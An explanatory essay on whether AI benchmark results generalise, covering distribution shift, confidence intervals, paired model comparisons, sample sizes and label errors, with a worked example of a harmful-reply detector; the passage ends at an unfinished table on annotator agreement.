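# Testing whether AI benchmark results hold outside the benchmark's own data

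## What it means for a benchmark result to hold elsewhere

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of test items and a rule for scoring a system's answers to them. An item may be an exam question, an X-ray image or a transcript of a conversation. Each item has a label, the answer or category that somebody, usually a human annotator, recorded as correct. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and researchers use them to show that a new method works. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by risk. Nearly everyone in these groups is interested in a target setting, meaning the data, users, models or tasks to which the conclusion is meant to apply, rather than in the test items themselves. External validity is the degree to which a conclusion holds in settings other than the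 one in which it was reached.

Modern benchmarking dates to the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had grown tired of funding grand promises about artificial intelligence. The agency began to publish data for concrete problems and to score every entrant on data it had held back. This made improvement easy to see, but whether improvement on one problem means anything for another is still a separate question.

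### Items, labels and scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how items were chosen for 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Of these benchmarks, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks and 31.2% used items generated by a language model, often in combination. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible items, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data.

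The way a benchmark's questions are written affects what a score can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it solves problems with large and awkward numbers.

Labelling can also narrow a benchmark. The pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, came from web search engines, and at least ten paid online workers judged each one. Pictures on which the workers disagreed were removed, which gave cleaner labels but excluded many of the ambiguous pictures that a classifier would meet in use. A benchmark's original distribution depends on both the source of its items and the way they were selected. Anything drawn from another source or selected by another process is out-of-distribution (OOD).

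A score on the chosen items is an estimate of something larger. Let f be a model, let x₁ to xₙ be the items and y₁ to yₙ their labels, and let ℓ be a scoring rule, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The measured error is the average over the items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over an unlimited supply of items from the same distribution. The error measured on n test items differs from it by sampling error, which tends to shrink as n grows. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions that together justify reading the measured error as an estimate of the expected error. The model must be independent of the test items, which rules out training on them; the items must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. No direct test exists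 for the second condition. Few benchmark authors seem to worry about the third, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### How far a claim reaches

If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, the narrowest claim is that it would solve roughly three quarters of further problems from the same contest. A broader claim covers problems from another source, and the broadest covers a general ability or success in real use. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the two broader kinds in their main example. One person concludes from good olympiad results that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

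Salaudeen and colleagues consider it reasonable to claim that olympiad scores predict accuracy on textbook questions, because olympiad problems often call for advanced undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra. That overstates the need for such techniques. The contest usually covers school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and a pupil can win a gold medal without having studied matrices. But the claim has the advantage that anyone can check it, since accuracy on textbook questions is what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, something that can be measured directly. An evaluator can give the textbook questions to one or more systems and see whether their olympiad scores predict the results.

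Expert-level reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that no single test measures directly, so a claim about it needs several kinds of evidence. The items would have to cover the parts of reasoning that matter. Scores would have to rise and fall with scores on other tests of reasoning and be largely unrelated to scores on tests of something else, such as memory for known problems. A system may well reason at an expert's level, but the olympiad score alone would not establish it. The score still has value even though it gives weak support for the broad claim. Salaudeen and colleagues are right to insist on this, since critics of benchmarks sometimes write as if a test that fails to measure "reasoning" measured nothing.

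In practice, claims based on a benchmark result tend to broaden without anyone noticing. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022), in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, illustrate this with SQuAD, a set of questions that a system answers by picking out a span of text from a Wikipedia article. Readers can take the same SQuAD score as a measure of span selection in Wikipedia, question answering in English, reading comprehension, or language understanding in general. The score is much weaker evidence for the last interpretation than for the first.

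A model could have the ability that its benchmark score suggests and still be the wrong one to deploy, because that decision also depends on how serious its mistakes are and whom they affect. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the step from ability to deployment as a separate inference, with conditions about usefulness, fairness across groups and wider side effects.

### Internal and external validity

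Much of the vocabulary for these problems in machine learning comes from *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues that sorted the evaluation failures described in 107 earlier survey papers. The review separates a learning problem, which is a particular dataset and metric, from a task, which is an abstract goal such as "classify images". A benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task.

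Internal validity concerns what happens within one learning problem. It typically fails when a method is compared with a badly tuned rival, or when test items leak into the training data. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images, about 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. When researchers removed the duplicates, model performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

External validity concerns whether a result on one learning problem holds for other problems, or for the task they are meant to represent. The review's most instructive case involves classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifiers learned to detect the tube. They scored well on the benchmark but failed disproportionately often on newly diagnosed patients, who had no drain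 yet and would have benefited most from a diagnosis. A larger test set with the same drains would only have measured the high score more precisely.

Under this division, a claim about more items from the same source concerns internal validity, and claims about other sources or broad abilities concern external validity. The division is not perfectly clear for labels, since Liao and colleagues count plain labelling mistakes as an internal problem but principled disagreement between annotators as an external one.

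Official usage is narrower. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses external validity to mean that results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal and external validity, so for some developers this is now a matter of compliance. It advises evaluators to make prompts, interaction style and difficulty resemble real use as far as practicable. That is sensible, and resemblance is a reason to expect a result to carry over, but an evaluator still has to check whether it does.

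### Which conclusion has to carry over

Whether a benchmark result holds elsewhere depends on which conclusion is drawn from it, because one set of scores supports several conclusions and some are more likely than others to hold on new data. The table below gives invented scores for three models, in percent of items correct. Models B and C differ only in that B's developers added an extra training method.

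| Model | Original benchmark | Items from another source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 78 | −14 |
| B (C plus the extra method) | 87 | 71 | −16 |
| C | 80 | 66 | −14 |

Every absolute score drops by at least 14 points. Model A's error rate rises from 8% to 22%, so the original figure would badly mislead anyone who needs to know how often it will be wrong. The ranking stays the same, so a buyer who only wants the best of the three models could use either column. The training method still helps, but by 5 points instead of 7. If a model must score 85 before release, only A and B pass in the original setting, and no model passes in the new one.

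In real data, models often keep their order even when their scores fall. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet supports claims about rankings far better than claims about absolute error. More recently, *SHELF* (2026) tested 24 embedding models (systems that turn text into lists of numbers for comparison) on identifying the subjects of library material. The rank correlation between two natural collections was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. The benchmark's own synthetic items also ranked models similarly to each natural collection, though the correlations were only 0.877 and 0.777 on an earlier, smaller panel of models. Agreement at that level is good enough to tell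 strong models from weak ones, but relying on it to choose between two closely ranked models is risky.

Model rankings sometimes fail to carry over to new data. Liao and colleagues cite a study that tested ImageNet models on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Training first on ImageNet helped models read the X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not more likely to do better on CheXpert. This is a good reason to test separately whether a method's benefit carries over and whether the ranking does. Gains can also shrink while the ranking stays the same. When experts relabelled ImageNet pictures so that each could have several correct labels, the relative gains of one model over another diminished.

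Of these conclusions, the choice of decision threshold is the least likely to hold in a new setting. Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and their operators choose a threshold above which the system acts. The right threshold depends on how the scores are distributed, how common the target is, and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. All of these can differ elsewhere, even if the detector still ranks cases equally well. Salaudeen and colleagues add that even when a property is measured perfectly, a claim about it can be invalid if the threshold does not suit the consequences of misclassification where the system is used.

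### A detector of harmful replies

Suppose people read 200 replies from one chatbot and label 40 of them harmful and 160 harmless. A detector, itself an AI model, then goes through the same replies and flags 34 of the harmful ones and 8 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Harmless | 8 | 152 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive items (harmful replies) that the detector marks positive, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of negative items that it marks negative, here 152 of 160, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of positive items in the set, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity and specificity describe the detector's behaviour on each kind of reply, while prevalence describes the mix of replies in the set.

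The operator of a second chatbot wants to run the same detector on its own traffic. The operator would like to know how many harmful replies the detector will miss, how many of its flags will be false alarms, and whether it is still better than a rival that did worse on the 200 replies. The answers depend on how the two settings differ.

### What can change between two settings

Statisticians sort such differences by whether they change p(x), how often each kind of item occurs; p(y), how often each label occurs; or p(y | x), the probability that label y is correct for item x.

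Input shift, which many papers call covariate shift, is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The second chatbot may write longer replies, or wrap dangerous instructions in fiction, although a given reply would get the same label whichever chatbot wrote it. The detector may never have seen such replies and may misclassify them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared such detectors on replies from different chatbots and found that their accuracy varied significantly with the chatbot. One cause it suggests is that some detectors were trained on a single chatbot's replies. The comparison measured accuracy with F1, which also changes with prevalence, so some of the variation could come from the mix of harmful and harmless replies rather than from their style.

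Prevalence shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each class is, p(y), while the distribution of items within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. The shift can be large. In the three test sets of *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78, 27 of 103 and 447 of 449 cases were malignant. The third set therefore has only two benign cases from which to estimate specificity.

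Harmful replies are usually far rarer than the 20% in the running example. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) counted 1,535 harmful replies in 41,944 prompt-reply pairs (3.66%), with rates ranging from 1.5% for one chatbot to 6.19% for another. If nothing but prevalence changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the second chatbot, because sensitivity is measured only on harmful replies and specificity only on harmless ones. But the share of flags that are correct falls when harmful replies are rarer, because false alarms make up more of what the detector flags.

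These two shifts are easy to confuse, since a stream with fewer harmful replies also has different inputs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference subtle. In one shift, the correct label for each item stays the same, while in the other, what each class looks like stays the same.

Labelling shift, often called concept shift, is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same item deserves a different label. The same work gives newspapers as an example, because whether a story counts as local or world news depends on where the paper is published. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes a medical version, called annotation shift, in which two health centres grade the same scan by slightly different rules. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the simplest mechanism, in which the boundary between classes moves and some positive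 items become negative. Prevalence then changes too, even though in pure labelling shift the items stay the same.

Harm is an obvious candidate for labelling shift. A reply may decline to give dangerous information and then explain how to search for it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists such replies among the cases that a labelling policy can leave ambiguous, and two companies could reasonably label them in opposite ways. Annotators also disagree when the policy stays the same. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which studies prompts rather than replies, 27.5% of a group of prompts with several annotators received a different harmful-or-harmless label on a second annotation. Such disagreement becomes labelling shift only if it consistently favours one label, for instance because the second operator's annotators are stricter.

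Two or three of these shifts can easily occur together. Castro and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of five types of shift in medical imaging, and the breast-tumour study judged all five relevant to its setting. Shifts also differ in the data needed to detect them. A difference in the second chatbot's style is detectable from its unlabelled replies. Labelling shift does not show in the replies or in the detector's output, so the second operator can discover it only by having people label some of its own replies under its own policy.

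## How the number of labelled items limits a score

The detector in the running example caught 34 of 40 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 85%. Another 40 harmful replies from the same chatbot would probably give a slightly different count, perhaps 31 or 36, even with the same detector. Before testing whether the 85% holds on a second chatbot, an operator should know how uncertain that figure is for the first, given that it comes from only 40 replies.

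### The standard error and the normal interval

Let θ be the share of all harmful replies from this chatbot that the detector would catch. Give each labelled reply a score of 1 if the detector catches it and 0 if not. One such score has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance nθ(1 − θ), and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The measured share, p̂, therefore has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

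SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Since θ is unknown, evaluators use p̂ instead. For a score of 34 out of 40, the estimated standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/40), or 5.6 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many labelled items.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. For the detector's sensitivity, the interval is 74% to 96%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this interval for language-model benchmarks and asks developers to report the standard error beside every score.

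The 95% refers to the method. If evaluators collected many sets of 40 replies and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain θ. The share that actually contain θ is the method's coverage, which is often well below 95% for the normal interval.

### Where the normal interval fails

If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, p̂ is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 19 of 20, it runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both errors, zero width and an upper limit above 100%, in real results. One of their examples is a 20-question test in which a model must spell strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter.

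Readers can spot an impossible interval, but the failure is harder to see when an event is rare. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the set has 15 items. The chance that none of the 15 shows the event is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, and the normal interval is then a single point at zero, so it misses the true rate. Its coverage therefore can't exceed 26%, whatever its nominal level. For sets of 20 items, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that nominal 95% normal intervals have an average coverage of 85.1%, with values close to zero at the extremes.

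Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, examined the common textbook rules of thumb for when the normal interval is safe and concluded that they "cannot be trusted". The bootstrap, a popular alternative, resamples the measured items with replacement thousands of times and uses the spread of the resulting averages. For a perfect score on 20 items, it still gives an interval of zero width, because every resample is also perfect.

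### The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals

The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids putting p̂ in place of θ in the standard error. It contains every value of θ that satisfies

(p̂ − θ)² ≤ z² · θ(1 − θ)/n

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In words, these are the true rates for which the measured share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, each rate having its own standard error. Solving the quadratic gives the two ends:

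[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is the score after adding about four imaginary items, half of them answered correctly. Adding them moves the interval away from 0 and 1, and has less effect as n grows.

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 34 of 40 | 74% to 96% | 71% to 93% |
| False alarms among harmless replies, 8 of 160 | 1.6% to 8.4% | 2.6% to 9.6% |
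| A perfect score, 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Bayesian statistics gives nearly the same interval. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about θ before seeing any data. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after S successes in n items the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S). The middle 95% of that distribution is a credible interval. For the detector's sensitivity, the distribution is Beta(35, 7) and the interval runs from 71% to 93%, the same as Wilson's after rounding. Given the prior, a credible interval contains θ with 95% probability. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way. The choice of prior has little effect on the interval with 40 items, but more with three.

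The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact method whose coverage never drops below the nominal level. This guarantee makes it wider than necessary, so Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval for small sets, or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rate, which is unknown for real benchmarks, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated their data. They drew 100 values of θ evenly between 0 and 1, and for each value they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this process five times. Even at 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so about one in 13 missed it instead of one in 20. Coverage was worse in smaller datasets, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals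 stayed close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes.

The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this comparison because the simulation drew θ from the interval's own prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the normal one and often did better.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a harsher test with 12 fixed success rates, seven of which were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%.

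| Items | Coverage of normal interval | Coverage of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% |

When Arawjo instead drew small subsets from real benchmark results, the normal interval's coverage was 84.9% at 15 items and 94.9% at 100. How far its coverage falls short therefore depends on how many scores are near 0% or 100%. But Wilson's interval takes only one line of code in standard software, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for right-or-wrong scores on a small set.

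### Items that share a passage

All these formulas treat the items as independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks usually have several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Let s_ic be the score on question i about passage c, and s̄ the average score over all n questions:

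SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

The triple sum runs over all pairs of different questions about the same passage. A pair adds to the total when both scores are above average or both are below it. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error needs little correction. If the scores within a passage are always identical, each passage counts as a single observation.

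Clustering can increase the standard error substantially. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller measured an ordinary standard error of 0.44 points and a clustered standard error of 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and clustering raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

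The running example could have the same problem. Suppose the 40 harmful replies came from ten conversations, four from each, and results for replies in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the sensitivity estimate would then be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large. The 40 replies would provide only as much information as 16 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 5.6 points to 8.9.

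The clustered formula is also unreliable with few items. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks in which each passage had its own success rate, scattered around the overall rate θ. In small sets, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each passage gave intervals with the right coverage; the ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not. The Bayesian method draws many candidate values for the overall rate and the spread between passages, then weights each candidate by how well it explains the number of correct answers per passage. Here too, the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes, so it could do worse on real passages. An evaluator with only ten passages should at least report that number, because the question count alone makes the result look far more precise than it is.

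### Comparing two models on the same items

The operator in the running example also wants to know whether the detector is really better than its rival. The detector classified 186 of the 200 replies correctly (93%). Suppose the rival classified 178 correctly (89%). If each had classified a different set of 200 replies, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be √(SE²_A + SE²_B), or 2.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

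They saw the same replies, though, and that helps. Some replies are hard for every detector, and this shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each item. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. For right-or-wrong scores there is a simpler way to see it. Replies that both detectors get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If b replies are right only for the detector and c only for the rival, the paired standard error is

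SE_paired = (1/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that when models are compared before and after extra training, the precision of the paired comparison depends on how many predictions change, so the size of the test set alone does not determine it. McNemar's test, the usual significance test here, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as b against c if each disagreement were a coin toss.

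| Only detector right | Only rival right | Difference | Paired SE | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 points | 1.7 points | 0.04 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 points | 2.8 points | 0.22 |

Both rows are consistent with scores of 186 and 178, so someone who knows only the totals can't tell which row is true. That is a good reason to publish results item by item.

For small sets, specialists disagree about the best paired interval. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian one. In Arawjo's simulations of sets of up to 100 items, a simple method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian interval (91.7% against 89.0%) and ran much faster. The Bonett and Price method adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items. On average, both methods had more than the nominal coverage, so choosing between them matters much less than choosing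 to pair.

Leaderboards add a further difficulty because they involve many comparisons at once. A ranking of nine models contains 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two statistically significant differences. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. After correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

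### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Let v be the variance of the item-by-item score difference and δ the true difference between the models. To detect δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v/δ²

independent items. Miller's worked example sets v to 1/9 and δ to 3 points, which gives 969 items, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. There is a slip in the example. Miller derives the 1/9 from two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, but under the stated assumptions that correlation gives 1/12, and the answer is then 727. The advice survives as a round number, though v varies so much between pairs of models that no single figure suits them all. For the detector and its rival, v is roughly the share of replies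 on which they disagree. Detecting a true 4-point difference would take about 290 replies if they disagree on 6% of them, and about 780 if they disagree on 16%.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, which adds noise to the score. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More answers per question would help little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions can reduce it.

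### Very small benchmarks

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so some developers use a micro-benchmark, a small subset chosen to represent the whole. Earlier work suggested that as few as ten items could be enough. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested this using stored results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. They compared four methods of choosing items against two kinds of random sampling, and repeated each test 50 times with different splits of the models and items.

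Their measure, the minimum detectable accuracy difference, is the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the subset puts them in the same order at least 80% of the time. To find it, they grouped pairs of models by the size of that gap, in steps of half a point, and checked how often the subset and the full benchmark agreed on the order.

With ten items, even the best selection method could not reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. With ten random items from MMLU, models had to be 20 points apart to be ordered reliably. Choosing items deliberately rather than at random helped most in the smallest subsets. By about 250 items (200 on GPQA, which has only 448 questions), random sampling did about as well, and every method had a minimum detectable difference of 2 points or less. Yauney and colleagues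 conclude that ranking fairly similar models often takes as many as 250 items.

Most people want to compare similar models. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs scored within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A subset of 25 items could not reliably rank any of those pairs. Even with 1,000 items, most methods had a minimum detectable difference of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs unresolved.

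Miller asks for nearly 1,000 items to detect a 3-point difference, while Yauney and colleagues need only 250 to separate models 2 points apart, because their standards differ. Yauney and colleagues require only that the better model comes out ahead four times in five, while Miller also requires the lead to be statistically significant. Without that requirement, the 1.96 drops out of the power formula and Miller's 969 items fall to about 87. The looser standard may be enough for a developer choosing between two cheap options, but being wrong one time in five is too often for a published claim that one model beats another.

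### Subgroups and rare failures

A benchmark can have enough items overall but too few in some subgroups to score them precisely. Bowyer and colleagues describe a version of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, that had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. In the running example, suppose eight of the 40 harmful replies concern medicines and the detector catches seven. The 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate in that subgroup runs from 53% to 98%. An evaluator who checks 20 subgroups should also expect about one of the 95% intervals to miss its true value, so the lowest subgroup score may be due to chance.

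Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 100 items still allows a failure rate of about 3%, which is three divided by the number of items. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever a report lists no complications, and gave it for sets of more than 30 cases. Drug regulators use it too, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies equally to subgroups by age or sex. The bound is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval for 0 of 100 is slightly higher,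 at 3.7%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 replies, an evaluator needs about 3,000 replies without one.

Measuring a detector's sensitivity takes many labels when harmful replies are rare. In the study of prompt-reply pairs described earlier, 3.66% of replies were harmful overall. At that rate, a random sample of 200 replies contains about seven harmful ones, and a detector that catches all seven could still miss up to 35% of harmful replies in general. Collecting 40 harmful replies would mean labelling about 1,100.

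A margin of error in percentage points can also mislead when the rate is low. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that evaluators should judge the margin relative to the rate. The detector's false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of about 3.5 points. On 100,000 harmless replies a day, the interval runs from 2,600 to 9,600 false alarms, and the operator would need far more reviewers at the high end than at the low end.

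### What an interval leaves out

Miller justifies the standard error by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Most benchmarks involve no random draw, so the super-population is whatever questions the benchmark's creators would have produced if they had continued in the same way. The resulting confidence interval describes the average score on more items of that kind. Miller goes too far in suggesting that this approach lets an evaluator study the underlying skill.

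Yauney and colleagues tested their subsets by splitting every benchmark in half, choosing items from one half and checking the resulting rankings on the other. When they chose from a whole benchmark at once, the rankings held almost equally well on the unseen half. This is good evidence against overfitting to particular items, but both halves came from the same source.

The interval of 71% to 93% therefore applies only to harmful replies from the original chatbot, labelled under the original policy. It doesn't account for labelling errors or for variation between datasets or tasks. If the second chatbot hides dangerous instructions in fiction and the detector catches only half of them, the interval from the first 200 labels will still exclude 50%. If the detector caught 3,400 of 4,000 harmful replies from the first chatbot, the interval would narrow to between 84% and 86%. The second operator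 might then trust it more, even though it would be no more accurate for the second chatbot.

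## How label errors and disagreement limit what a test can show

The intervals in the previous section treat every label as correct. But labels come from people, or from rules that people write, and some are wrong. A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the error from wrong labels.

### Random label errors

Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the item and of the model's answer. A model with true accuracy a earns credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is, on average,

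a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

At a label error rate e of 5%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%. Since true accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2e, the measured gap between two models shrinks by a tenth. Their order stays the same, but detecting the smaller gap requires about 23% more items.

In this example, the 95% model is marked wrong on 9.5% of items. In half of those cases (4.75% of all items), the model was right and the label was wrong. Anyone who builds a harder benchmark from items that models fail will therefore collect wrong labels too.

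Label errors distort measured sensitivity more than measured accuracy when positive items are rare. If 5% of the labels in the running example were wrong at random, about 8 of the 40 replies labelled harmful would really be harmless, and a perfect detector would have a measured sensitivity of about 79%. Annotators probably make fewer mistakes than that on plainly harmless replies, but at a prevalence of 3.66%, wrongly labelling even 1% of harmless replies as harmful would make about a fifth of the "harmful" labels false.

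### Errors that favour one model

Real label errors are rarely spread evenly. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) summarises a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten common test sets, including 6% in ImageNet. Correcting the labels did not change the model rankings on the full ImageNet test set. The smaller ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 only when the researchers raised the share of formerly mislabelled pictures by 6 percentage points. They thought this happened because larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes from the training data. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) correctly cites the same study as evidence that label errors can lead people to choose the worse model, but the study found this only with more label errors than ImageNet had.

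On a small set, a few errors are enough. Suppose that, under correct labels, 20 of the 200 replies are right only for the detector and 12 only for its rival. If five of those 20 have wrong labels and the other labels are correct, the count becomes 15 to 17 and the rival wins. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, give the general condition. Let q_b be the share of correct labels where only the better model is right, and q_w the share where only the worse one is. The measured gap points the wrong way, on average, when

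(2q_b − 1) · P(only better right) < (2q_w − 1) · P(only worse right)

This can happen only if labels are less accurate where the better model is right, for instance because the worse model trained on part of the test set.

Relabelling experiments show that label errors can both lower and raise a model's score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because earlier models failed on them. When corrected labels counted as well as the original ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But that scoring still rewarded answers that matched a wrong original label. On the images scored without that credit, the same model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers originally marked wrong, 26% became right, and of those originally marked right, 13% became wrong, so the result changed for about 18% of the images although the total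 rose by only one percentage point.

*RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object appears in a picture. The rankings by sensitivity and by the share of "yes" answers that were correct stayed roughly the same. But the ranking by F1, POPE's main metric, which combines the two, changed a great deal, and some of the top models fell to the bottom.

Relabelling a whole benchmark is expensive, so it helps to know which items are most likely to be mislabelled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability from its pattern of answers. An item is suspect if able models fail it and weak ones pass. Of the items that the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were copied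 from older datasets. Land also found that some models agreed with the wrong labels unusually often, which is a reason to suspect that they had learned those labels.

### What agreement between annotators shows

Evaluators rarely know the label error rate, but they can estimate it by having two people label the same items. If each person makes mistakes independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 92% agreement implies an error rate of about 4%.

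Raw agreement can be high by chance when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

| Replies each annotator marks harmful | Both mark harmful | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
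|---|---|---|---|---|
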